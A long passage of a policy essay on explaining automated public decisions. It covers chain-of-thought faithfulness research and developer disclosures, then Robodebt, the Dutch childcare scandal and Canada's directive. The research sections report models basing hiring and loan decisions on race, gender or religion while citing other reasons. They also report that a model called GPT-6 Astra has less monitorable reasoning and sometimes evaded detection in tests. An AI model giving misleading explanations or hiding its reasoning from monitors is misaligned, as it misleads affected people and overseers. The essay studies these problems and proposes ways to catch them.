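Each rejected applicant in this experiment could have received a sensible letter about his experience and qualifications, with nothing in the letter or the trace to show that the same CV under another name had earned an interview. The employer could have found out only by comparing decisions or looking inside the model. Karvonen and Marks looked inside several open models and found activation patterns that corresponded to race and gender. Neutralising those patterns brought the gaps below 2.5%, which supports the view that the models had been using this information, regardless of their written reasoning.

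The study is a limited guide to real hiring because most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description and it compared only two racial groups and two genders. But a larger study, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), found similar omissions when seven models decided on job interviews, loans and university places. It used software that proposes factors that might affect a decision, produces pairs of applications that differ in one of them, and checks whether the outcome shifts. The software reports a factor if the shift is statistically significant and the model cites the factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

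Two loan applications in one test differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the approval it found that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Either explanation would look reasonable to a judge who saw only that one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its two decisions differed.

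The models openly discussed many other factors that affected their decisions, including how near a job applicant lived. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned factor may be legitimate, and that some of their paired applications may also have differed in unintended ways. Their software tests only the factors it proposes, so it might test the welfare agency's files for religion and gender but never for a gap in hospital appointments.

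### Explanations that help people predict

Another weakness of cue tests is that they count failures that become rarer as models improve, because a better model is less likely to follow a bad cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) emphasises this weakness and proposes an alternative based on prediction. If an explanation describes how a model decides, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

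They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees, bank customers and others, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. One task was to say whether a patient had heart disease. They then picked a real profile that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models predicted the first model's answer for this second profile, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. Across seven datasets, including one of moral dilemmas, this gave 7,000 pairs of cases. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

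gain = (A₁ − A₀) ÷ (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. If they were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, their errors would fall by a third, so the gain would be 33%.

Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The gains ranged from 11% to about 37%, and the conclusion held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the final explanations. This is good news for the disability claimant, who needs to make a similar kind of prediction: whether the agency would decide differently if he sent in records from a private clinic.

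Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models' explanations contained information about the models that an outsider would lack. They replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better for every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But the substitutes still delivered gains of 28 to 33%, about nine-tenths as much as the originals. Most of the benefit therefore came from an intelligent guess at why anyone would give that answer, which requires no access to the model.

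Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations met this definition, and the rate for the leading models was mostly between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to let a car continue and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. At a rate of 7%, a welfare agency that sent 1,000 letters explaining its decisions might mislead 70 people about what would change the result, although rates for simple two-way judgements may not hold for benefit cases.

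The average also masks large differences between subjects. The gain from explanations was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. A disability review involves some of both, since the agency has to interpret medical facts and then decide how much weight to give a person's account. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average like this may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

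*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) takes a less favourable view. It presents self-explanations as unlikely to reflect real introspection and existing tests as unsuitable for them, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Randomness does limit how well anyone can predict a model. Mayne and colleagues estimated that limit for one model, Qwen3-32B, at a gain of 77.8%. Its explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score. Randomness still matters when testing a single decision. If engineers rerun the claimant's file once without the gap and get a different recommendation, the difference may be due to chance. If the model recommends ending the benefit in 18 of 20 runs with the gap and in 2 of 20 without it, they have much better evidence that the gap affected the recommendation.

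Developers may also be able to make traces more faithful. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. This raised the accuracy of a monitor reading the traces by 35 points on questions with planted cues, but by 2 points on more varied questions. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. The method seems to work best on the kind of influence the developer has thought to train for, but a welfare agency will often worry about influences that nobody foresaw.

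### A monitor can fail or succeed for other reasons

A reasoning trace has to be useful to its reader as well as faithful. Li and colleagues argue from two experiments that faithfulness and monitorability should be tested separately.

In their first experiment, Li and colleagues had models analyse 200 pieces of computer code for security flaws, to test whether the written analysis had any connection with the computation. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they found a pattern of activation associated with identifying a flaw and suppressed it while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning played a part in the answer, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and is far from proof that the written analyses were faithful.

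They then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury agreed with human graders 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct, without reading any, would have produced 53% agreement. The jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses by three different models.

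One of those analyses was a warning that a program could reserve too little memory for a piece of text because of the characters marking its end. The jury unanimously accepted this coherent explanation, but it was wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same marker. A human expert who saw the same material as the jury rejected the explanation. Two human graders agreed moderately well across the cases, so people could extract more from this material than the jury did. The monitor's poor score therefore did not show that the traces were unfaithful.

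The second experiment used exam questions with a cue attributing a wrong answer to an expert. Li and colleagues selected 22 cases, including 11 in which the cue had changed the model's answer, and asked a monitor to tell the two groups apart. The monitor classified all 22 correctly, but it knew the correct answers and every changed answer was wrong, so a rule that looked only at the final answer would have scored just as well. Most of the reasoning traces mentioned the expert, which did not prove that the expert had influenced the computation in the way they described. Seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the effect failed.

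A welfare agency could easily confuse these findings when it buys a model. The developer might truthfully report that a monitor catches 95% of wrongly decided claims. That would help the agency find errors, but it would not entitle an official to tell a claimant that the trace gives the real reason for the decision. Even if the developer proved that the traces are faithful, the agency's officials or software might still accept bad medical reasoning in them. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes such a claim should name the property they are claiming, describe the evidence, and mark each step from computation to trace to output to monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed. An agency could require this in its contract without waiting for legislation.

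Monitoring a model's written reasoning is still useful. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors that read chains of thought caught more misbehaviour in practical settings than monitors that saw only a model's actions. A company can benefit from this even if the chains of thought are incomplete, as long as it does not treat an unflagged one as proof that nothing is wrong.

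### What developers reported in 2026

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, and the public depends largely on developers' disclosures for information about the newest ones. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules, and that developers need ways to check models without relying on the chain of thought.

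Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, in its fuller system card for Astra, described "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" and disclosed that Astra could complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. It still finds some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in the more capable models. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but that its chain of thought was still legible and informative.

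These disclosures are hard to compare because each company uses its own tests, and most of the tests are private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. The disclosures also concern a particular kind of failure. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines the decline as a fall in how much the chain of thought reveals about the model's misbehaviour. A model that ends a benefit because of a gap in hospital appointments is not misbehaving in this sense, and none of the three companies has reported how often its traces would include such a fact. The disclosure that models can now do more without writing anything down may matter more to the claimant.

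### Difficult tasks and important ones

A model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and Korbak and colleagues note that it may also tend to do so on easy ones. The written reasoning is safer to rely on when the model needs it to do the task, because a change in training can weaken the tendency to write out reasoning it doesn't need.

How much a model needs written reasoning depends on how hard the task is for it. This can vary independently of the stakes, which depend on what happens to people afterwards, as in these invented tasks.

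| | Little written reasoning needed | Much written reasoning needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Refusing a parking permit because a bill is out of date | Solving a very hard logic puzzle |
| **High stakes** | Ending a benefit because of a gap in hospital appointments | Working out entitlement over nine years of changing rules and earnings |

A rule that required fuller traces as the stakes rose would work fairly well for the nine-year calculation, because the model would have to record intermediate results that an expert could check. It would work badly for the gap. A model can read that file and settle on a recommendation with almost no written reasoning, then write a page about the March report because the rule requires one. That page would reveal little about why the model made its recommendation.

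Karvonen and Marks suggest that this is what happened with the CVs. Screening applicants does not require long chains of reasoning, and a model can easily find a plausible justification for either result. They think the reasoning may reflect the decision more accurately on harder tasks. They did not vary the difficulty of their task, so this remains a hypothesis, though it fits what Korbak and colleagues argue.

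An important decision that is difficult for people may be easy for a model, which may then not need to write out its reasoning. Disability files can run to hundreds of pages, and a Nevada referee needed three hours for an unemployment claim that software could summarise in minutes. A legislature that used officials' working time to identify the cases with informative written reasoning would often choose the wrong ones. Its list would also go out of date, because each generation of models can do more without writing out its reasoning. Even so, Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks from AI, such as sabotage that requires planning and concealment, probably need extended reasoning. OpenAI suspects that Astra's ability to avoid detection may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which is reassuring only while the important tasks need more.

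Even in a hard case, the model may not need to write out the reasoning that decides the outcome. Suppose it must calculate the man's earnings over nine years and also judge whether his account of his pain is credible. It needs to write out the calculation, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But it may judge his credibility without writing anything down, and that judgment may decide the case. Twelve pages of accurate calculations would then make the decision look more transparent than it is.

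Requiring longer traces would not solve the problem. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness. The model with the longest traces in his study ranked tenth out of twelve for faithfulness, while the one with the second-shortest traces ranked second. Hase and Potts got much better results from training a model to be faithful than from setting it to reason for longer. When someone's livelihood is at stake, a court can reasonably ask an official for a fuller explanation because the official can reread the file and reconsider, but a model given the same instruction may just write more.

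To find out which of its decisions depend on written reasoning, the agency could take a sample of past files, have the model recommend a result without writing out any reasoning, and compare the results with the originals. If the recommendations for a type of case hardly change, the model does not need its written reasoning for those cases, and the agency should not present that reasoning to claimants as the reason for the decision. It would have to rely on reruns of the file instead, even when the case was easy for the model.

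Officials should still read the traces in easy cases, because a trace can reveal a bad reason even when the model had no need to write it down. If the trace in the claimant's case mentioned the gap, an official could ask him about it before the benefit stopped, but a trace that omitted the gap would be very weak evidence of whether it had mattered.

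## Are the stakes of a single decision the right measure?

Reruns, careful reading of traces and individually written letters all cost money, so someone has to choose which decisions get them. The obvious candidates are the decisions that matter most to the people they affect. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024), in *Algorithmic decision-making*, call this idea the Simple Stakes Thesis, which holds that a person affected by an algorithmic decision has a right to an explanation if and only if the stakes are high.

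Some critics think the thesis is too simple. They argue that a minor decision may belong to a high-stakes pattern of decisions, and that even the minor decision may then create a right to an explanation. The right would be more demanding than people had recognised, and the stakes would be much harder to apply as a test, because an official looking at one file can't tell what pattern it belongs to.

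The parking permit system that wrongly rejects every bill from one electricity supplier fits that description. A longer letter to each resident about her own bill might add very little, because an explanation would have to cover the pattern of rejections to be much use.

*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, rejects most versions of a right to an explanation, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. If the paper is correct, high stakes usually won't create such a right. A legislature could still require explanations to prevent harm, and it would need to know which kind of explanation prevents the most.

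### Many small errors or a few large ones

Suppose a licensing office makes 2 million small decisions a year, and a benefits office makes 1,000 decisions about disability payments. These figures are invented.

| | Licensing office | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions (5%) | 100,000 | 50 |
| Loss from each wrong decision | $40 | $60,000 |
| Total loss | $4 million | $3 million |
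| Cost of one individual explanation | $3 | $300 |
| Cost of explaining every decision | $6 million | $300,000 |

The two offices do similar amounts of harm, but individual explanations make financial sense only for the benefits office. There, they would cost $300,000 and save $1 million if they led to a third of the errors being corrected, and they would break even at one error in ten. At the licensing office, they would cost more than all the harm they could prevent. A $200,000 review of the whole licensing system would save $2 million if it found the cause of half the errors and let the office fix it.

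The review succeeds because many of the licensing errors share a cause. If half the errors at the benefits office also shared one, a $200,000 review would save $1.5 million there and do better than the letters. But it is hard to find a pattern in only 50 errors, and a mistake about someone's disability is more likely to come from something peculiar to that person's file, such as treatment at a private clinic. At 50 cents each, explanations would also pay for themselves at the licensing office if they corrected a quarter of its errors.

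High stakes in a single decision are therefore a reason to explain that decision, while high combined stakes across many decisions are a reason to review the whole system. A system that makes many serious decisions needs both, as two scandals showed.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, the automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains that the department took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the job, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight.

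Suppose a student is employed by a shop all year but works for only half of it, earning A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She claims benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring no earnings. Her A$20,800 averaged over 26 fortnights is A$800 a fortnight, so the calculation shows A$800 of undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits. If a recipient couldn't explain such a difference to the department's satisfaction, the department assumed that it had overpaid them, blamed them for the overpayment, added a 10% fee and began collecting.

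The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved A$475 million in compensation. That is roughly A$4,000 each, a large sum for someone on benefits, and Beach noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to these debts. The Simple Stakes Thesis would have given most of the 433,000 a right to an explanation, but they rarely got a useful one. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, found that the early letters were unclear and that many people who complained had not realised the department would average their income.

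One sentence explaining the averaging would have helped the student a good deal, because she could have seen why the figure was wrong and sent in her payslips. She still would not have known that the department had almost no legal power to use averaging this way, as its own lawyers had warned in December 2014.

Some people did find this out by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in about 114. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* adds that, according to the public inquiry into the scheme, the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those 114 decisions. But the hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. The department did not appeal its losses to the next level, where decisions usually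 became public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation against one such appeal said it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". A person who won her appeal could therefore learn exactly what was wrong with her debt, but the department kept using averaging to demand money from other people.

Scrutiny of the whole system did not guarantee a better result. Glenn had access to key documents, met the department's staff and examined the rules behind the software. He concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made each decision. He had assessed whether the system calculated correctly from its data, but the main fault was treating a yearly total as evidence of fortnightly income. In a better review, he would have asked what law allowed this, and he would have needed the 2014 advice to answer. The Royal Commission into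 the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that department heads have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

The danger from scale was visible from the start. According to Glenn, staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year by hand, and the department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17. The stakes for each person were about the same as before, but one faulty rule could now do almost forty times as much harm.

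### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes in their paperwork. A parent who could not document part of her childcare spending might lose the whole year's allowance and owe tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

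Some of the injustice began before any official opened a file. A model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as one of the indicators. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why the model had scored a file as high-risk.

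For these parents, being selected for a check was the first step towards losing the whole allowance. Anyone who rated the stakes of the scoring alone would have rated them too low, because nobody had refused anything yet and an honest applicant seemed to lose only some time. A letter ending the benefit could then truthfully have cited a missing receipt without mentioning why an official had looked for it.

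| | What an individual explanation could have revealed | What a system-wide explanation could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The department had averaged this person's income, so payslips could disprove the debt | The same unlawful method lay behind hundreds of thousands of debts |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Which document was missing and, if the explanation covered the risk score, that nationality had counted | The model used nationality for everyone, and how much more often it sent foreign parents for checks |

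An individual explanation can expose a fault in the whole system if the reader recognises the fault. A parent who learned that her nationality had raised her score could have complained of discrimination without knowing about anyone else's case. But few people on Australian benefits could have recognised that averaging was unlawful, since that took a lawyer's knowledge of the social security statute.

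Australia faces a similar question again. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the employment department was about to resume some of its most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients, more than two years after it began suspending those penalties because of an error-riddled IT system. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the scheme's unlawful decisions. Better letters to individual recipients couldn't answer that objection, which is about whether the whole system now works.

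### Cases and rules

American constitutional law draws a comparable distinction, based on two disputes over property taxes in Denver. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had charged landowners for paving their street, according to how much the work benefited each owner's land. It let them object in writing but gave them no hearing. The US Supreme Court held that they were entitled to argue their case and offer evidence. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a property owner complained that it, too, had been given no hearing. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule affects more than a few people, the government cannot practicably hear them all, and that they are protected instead by their power, direct or remote, over those who make the rule.

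The size of the loss does not explain the different results, since a 40% increase in a large building's valuation could easily cost its owner more than a share of the paving. But the paving charge depended on facts about each piece of land, which its owner might know better than the city did, while the increase in valuations did not depend on anything about a particular owner.

Lawyers distinguish adjudication, which decides individual cases, from rulemaking, which sets general policy. A federal agency that makes a rule must normally publish the proposal, accept comments and state the rule's basis and purpose. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), an agency has to explain a new policy publicly, and courts then usually presume that its individual decisions under the policy are correct.

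Automated systems make rules and individual decisions harder to separate. Averaging was in effect a rule, but people experienced it as hundreds of thousands of decisions about their own debts. A model trained on past files may also apply rules that no official wrote or noticed, such as treating a two-year gap in hospital appointments as a sign of recovery. Holmes's argument depends on people being able to put pressure on whoever makes a rule, which they can't do if they don't know the rule exists.

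One could therefore treat any pattern a model applies to everyone as a rule, which the agency would have to find, publish and defend. The disability claimant could still answer that a private clinic had treated him during the gap, since that is a fact about him alone. This goes beyond the Denver cases, which were about hearings, but it applies their reasoning about who can contribute what.

### Simplicity, suspicion and discretion

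Whether a decision needs an explanation might also depend on how simple it is. Pasquale would exempt only decisions that are both simple and low in stakes, and he thinks few qualify. Simplicity is a sensible condition because a simple decision leaves little to explain, but it is easy to misjudge. Robodebt used a simple calculation, dividing yearly income by 26, and was unlawful because the statute and people's working lives were more complicated. Two million simple decisions can also share one fault, so an agency that used the exemption should still have to check its decisions as a group.

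Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a wider test. In their view, society expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. The suspicion may come from the information behind the decision, an odd result, or the decision-maker's incentives, as when company directors could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

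No single condition determines whether an explanation should be required. Weaker evidence of error may be enough if an injury is serious and someone could clearly remedy it, and strong evidence can justify asking for an explanation of a fairly minor harm. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of newly qualified doctors, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not because they make fewer errors and their time is worth more.

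Unlike the stakes alone, this test directs effort towards probable mistakes. Suppose the licensing office explained its decisions only on request, and that half of the 100,000 people it had wronged asked, along with 2% of everyone else. It would write 88,000 explanations for $264,000. If these corrected a third of the 50,000 errors among them, they would save about $667,000. Explaining decisions on request would therefore save this office more than it cost, even though explaining every decision did not.

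People often have no reason to suspect an error they cannot see. A Dutch parent, for example, did not know how the tax authority treated other parents. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a partial solution in American discrimination law. A person usually needs some evidence of intentional bias before the other side must explain itself, but in areas such as housing and employment, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude one race or gender can be enough. Published figures about a whole system could therefore give a person grounds to demand an explanation of her own case.

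Discretion is another possible trigger. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), advice for Australian officials who commission legislation, warns that Senate committees will check whether a bill lets an automated system make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether the system might apply preset criteria inflexibly to cases that need judging on their merits. Discretion is a good reason to require an individual explanation, because reading the statute won't tell someone why the agency chose one lawful outcome over another. But rules that leave no discretion should still be public. Averaging left almost nothing to anyone's judgement, and lawyers could have challenged it sooner if the department had publicly explained the rule and its legal basis.

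### When people can appeal

An easy appeal lowers the stakes of a decision and can justify a shorter explanation, but the permit applicant still has to know which document to replace. An appeal can also be much harder than it looks. Under Robodebt, the department stopped using its powers to get pay records from employers and left people to find the records themselves, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. After the inquiry, debt letters still gave limited information about why or how a debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

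Successful appeals will not stop the same error from recurring unless someone has to act on them. Under the bill that Kyrou described, the president of a new tribunal would have to tell ministers about systemic problems that emerged from its cases, and the tribunal would have to publish any decision that its president thought involved a significant conclusion of law. Kyrou would like to think that these powers would have led the tribunal to confront averaging by March 2017, more than two years before the government gave it up. That may be optimistic, since Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the case. Even so, these requirements are a fairly easy way to turn explanations of single cases into knowledge about the system.

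### Who decides how much is at stake?

An agency knows its own work best, but it also saves money by rating its decisions as minor. Canada tries to limit this problem by making agencies score their systems with a standard questionnaire. The number of decisions is harder to dispute than their importance, and Australia's department knew how many interventions it was planning. A legislature could require a published review of any system that makes more than, say, 100,000 decisions a year, regardless of how the agency rates the stakes.

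An agency might split a system into several smaller ones to stay under the limit, and its own count may miss most of the people a shared model affects. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whom to detain before trial. If the head of the company that makes it told the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, the change could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, but each court would see only its own cases. The total would therefore have to include everyone who uses the model, and the developer is best placed to supply it.

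Another option is to require some disclosure whatever a system's risk rating. Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of the Australian parliament, has proposed a bill that would require the government to be open about where it uses automated decisions, but would mandate human oversight and override only for high-risk ones. She introduced it in September (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). If an agency wrongly rated a system as low-risk under such a law, people would lose the human override, but they would still know the system existed and could dispute the rating.

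Like the *Mathews* test, such a rating is based on averages. Most residents who are refused a parking permit lose an afternoon, but a man who drives his wife to dialysis three times a week could lose much more, and the city can't learn that from a proof of address. It could let people say, on the form or after a refusal, that they depend on the permit, and have an official explain and reconsider those cases. Some applicants would exaggerate and take up officials' time. The more serious problem is that people in the worst trouble may be the least able to ask. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the designers of each compliance programme consult advocacy groups and record which vulnerable people it might affect, which gives the agency some of the work of identifying them.

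Sometimes nobody can estimate the stakes in advance, as when an agency adopts a new model whose errors no one has yet seen. The agency can still keep each file, the version of the model that processed it and the output. If it later turns out that a refused permit kept someone from dialysis, or that 3,000 refusals had the same cause, the agency can use these records to reconstruct what happened. It may be unable to do that from the refusal letters alone.

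## What do current rules on automated decisions require at each level of consequence?

Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has scored federal departments' systems by the stakes of their decisions and sorted them into four levels, with heavier duties at the higher ones. Most other rules set a single threshold, and everyone whose case meets it has the same right to an explanation, however much they have lost.

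### Scoring a system

Each department works out the level by completing a questionnaire about its own system. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description of the questionnaire, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. They cover the effects on people, including how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, but also the project, the algorithm and the data. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation and safeguards such as audit trails. A department that earns at least 80% of those points deducts 15% from its risk points. If R is the number of risk points, then:

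score = R ÷ 169, or 0.85 × R ÷ 169 with strong safeguards

A system that scores up to 25% is Level I, which means little or no impact. Level II runs to 50%, Level III to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV. The directive does not bind cities, so suppose a federal department ran both the parking permit system and the disability benefit system. The scores in this example are invented.

| Risk area | Maximum points | Parking permit | Disability benefit |
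|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 4 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 5 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 6 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 14 | 26 |
| Total | 169 | 36 (21%) | 98 (58%) |
| Level | | I | III |

At Level III, a human must make the final decision. If the agency improves its other safeguards, earns 62 points for them and completes a new assessment, its score falls to 49%. That is Level II, where the model may end benefits without an official. The deduction has some logic because better safeguards should prevent some wrong decisions, but it lets the agency drop the human safeguard even though each claimant has as much to lose as before.

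Two systems that affect people equally can end up at different levels, because the type of decision and its impact account for only 60 of the 169 points. A system that scored the maximum on both and zero elsewhere would get 36%, which puts it at Level II. A system could also reach Level III through its data and design alone. Neither extreme is likely, since a system that decides about people's health will usually hold sensitive data too. Counting an opaque algorithm as a risk is also reasonable, because opacity makes errors harder to find.

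A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But for questions about risks, the rule rewards departments for not knowing, since one that had never studied how long people go without income after a wrong decision could get a lower risk score than one that had found out.

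### What each level requires

Appendix C of the directive lists the duties that vary by level. The government revised the directive in 2023 and began a fourth review in 2024. The table follows *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Government of Canada's draft for that review. The adopted wording probably differs from the draft in places, since later official guides use different section numbers. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada.

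| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | General account on a website | General account, plus an individual explanation with each denial | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human decides | A human decides |
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
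| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The general account covers the data a system uses, the criteria it applies and the principal factors behind its decisions. The individual explanation goes to anyone the department denies a benefit or service or takes regulatory action against. It must state the reason for the decision, describe how the system arrived at its output, including the principal factors, and explain how officials used that output. The draft therefore requires both a justification and a causal explanation. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already distinguished between a published explanation of common results and an individual one with each denial.

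Under this wording, the letter to the disability claimant could not cite only the March report, because the gap in his hospital appointments led the model to its recommendation. The permit applicant would get less than she needs, because at Level I the department owes her only the general account, which might list an out-of-date bill among several common grounds for refusal. It would take the department almost no effort to tell her that her own bill was the problem.

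Canada's scale has four levels but only two kinds of explanation, so someone facing an irreversible decision at Level IV gets the same kind as someone facing a short-term one at Level II. Scrutiny of the system does increase above Level II, through senior approval, more outside experts and a human decision. The directive does not replace other legal duties, so a court could still apply *Vavilov* and require reasons that reflect the stakes.

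Some duties are the same at every level. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI, departments must test the data and the model for accuracy and bias before using a system, and keep the data traceable. In its presentation *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments also record complaints and each time officials overrule a system, and use those records to look for faults in the system. A department that did so might notice that its permit system was rejecting every bill from one electricity supplier. The Secretariat also proposed dropping the duty to release a system's source code, because departments no longer had to release any other source code.

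### Systems that escape the scale

The directive covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone. It applies even to a system that only summarises a file for an official who then judges eligibility, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, which refused pandemic support to the woman in *Mitchell*, is exempt under its founding statute. The directive also excludes national security systems and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed.

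A further exemption covers systems that only perform calculations or apply clear criteria from a statute, such as a minimum age of 18. The permit system might qualify if it only compared the date on a bill with a limit set by regulation, but it would not if it had to judge whether a document proved where someone lived. The exemption is safe only if someone has checked that the calculation is the one the law prescribes. The department could have claimed it for Robodebt because dividing a year's income by 26 is a calculation, but officials had devised that method themselves, without support in the statute. The scheme also matched data from two sources, which the guide lists as within scope when officials use the result.

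The guide covers systems that estimate the probability of fraud or select people for extra scrutiny, so it would cover a risk score like the one in the Dutch childcare scandal. But a parent selected for a check would get no individual explanation of the selection unless it counted as regulatory action, because selection is not a denial.

Outside experts are the main check on how a department scores its own system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to validate the questionnaire answers first and, if they find discrepancies, to pause until the department has dealt with them. Systems at Level I need no outside review, so a department that wrongly scores a system at 24%, within Level I, also avoids the experts who might have corrected the score. The department selects the reviewers itself and can pay them, though they must disclose conflicts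 of interest.

Departments must publish the completed questionnaire even at Level I, which provides another check. Readers would still need to know how officials use the system. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI, notes that a system's behaviour can depend on workflows and data arrangements that nobody has documented.

Enforcement is internal. The 2023 version let the Treasury Board take any measure against a department that the Financial Administration Act allowed. It included no procedure for a refused applicant to complain that the department had chosen the wrong level.

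### Significant and solely automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people enforceable rights against companies and public bodies. Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only on certain grounds, such as explicit consent or authorisation by statute. Article 15 lets the person obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, also mentions an explanation of the decision itself, but recitals are not binding, as the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2022) points out. Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR included a right to have a particular decision explained.

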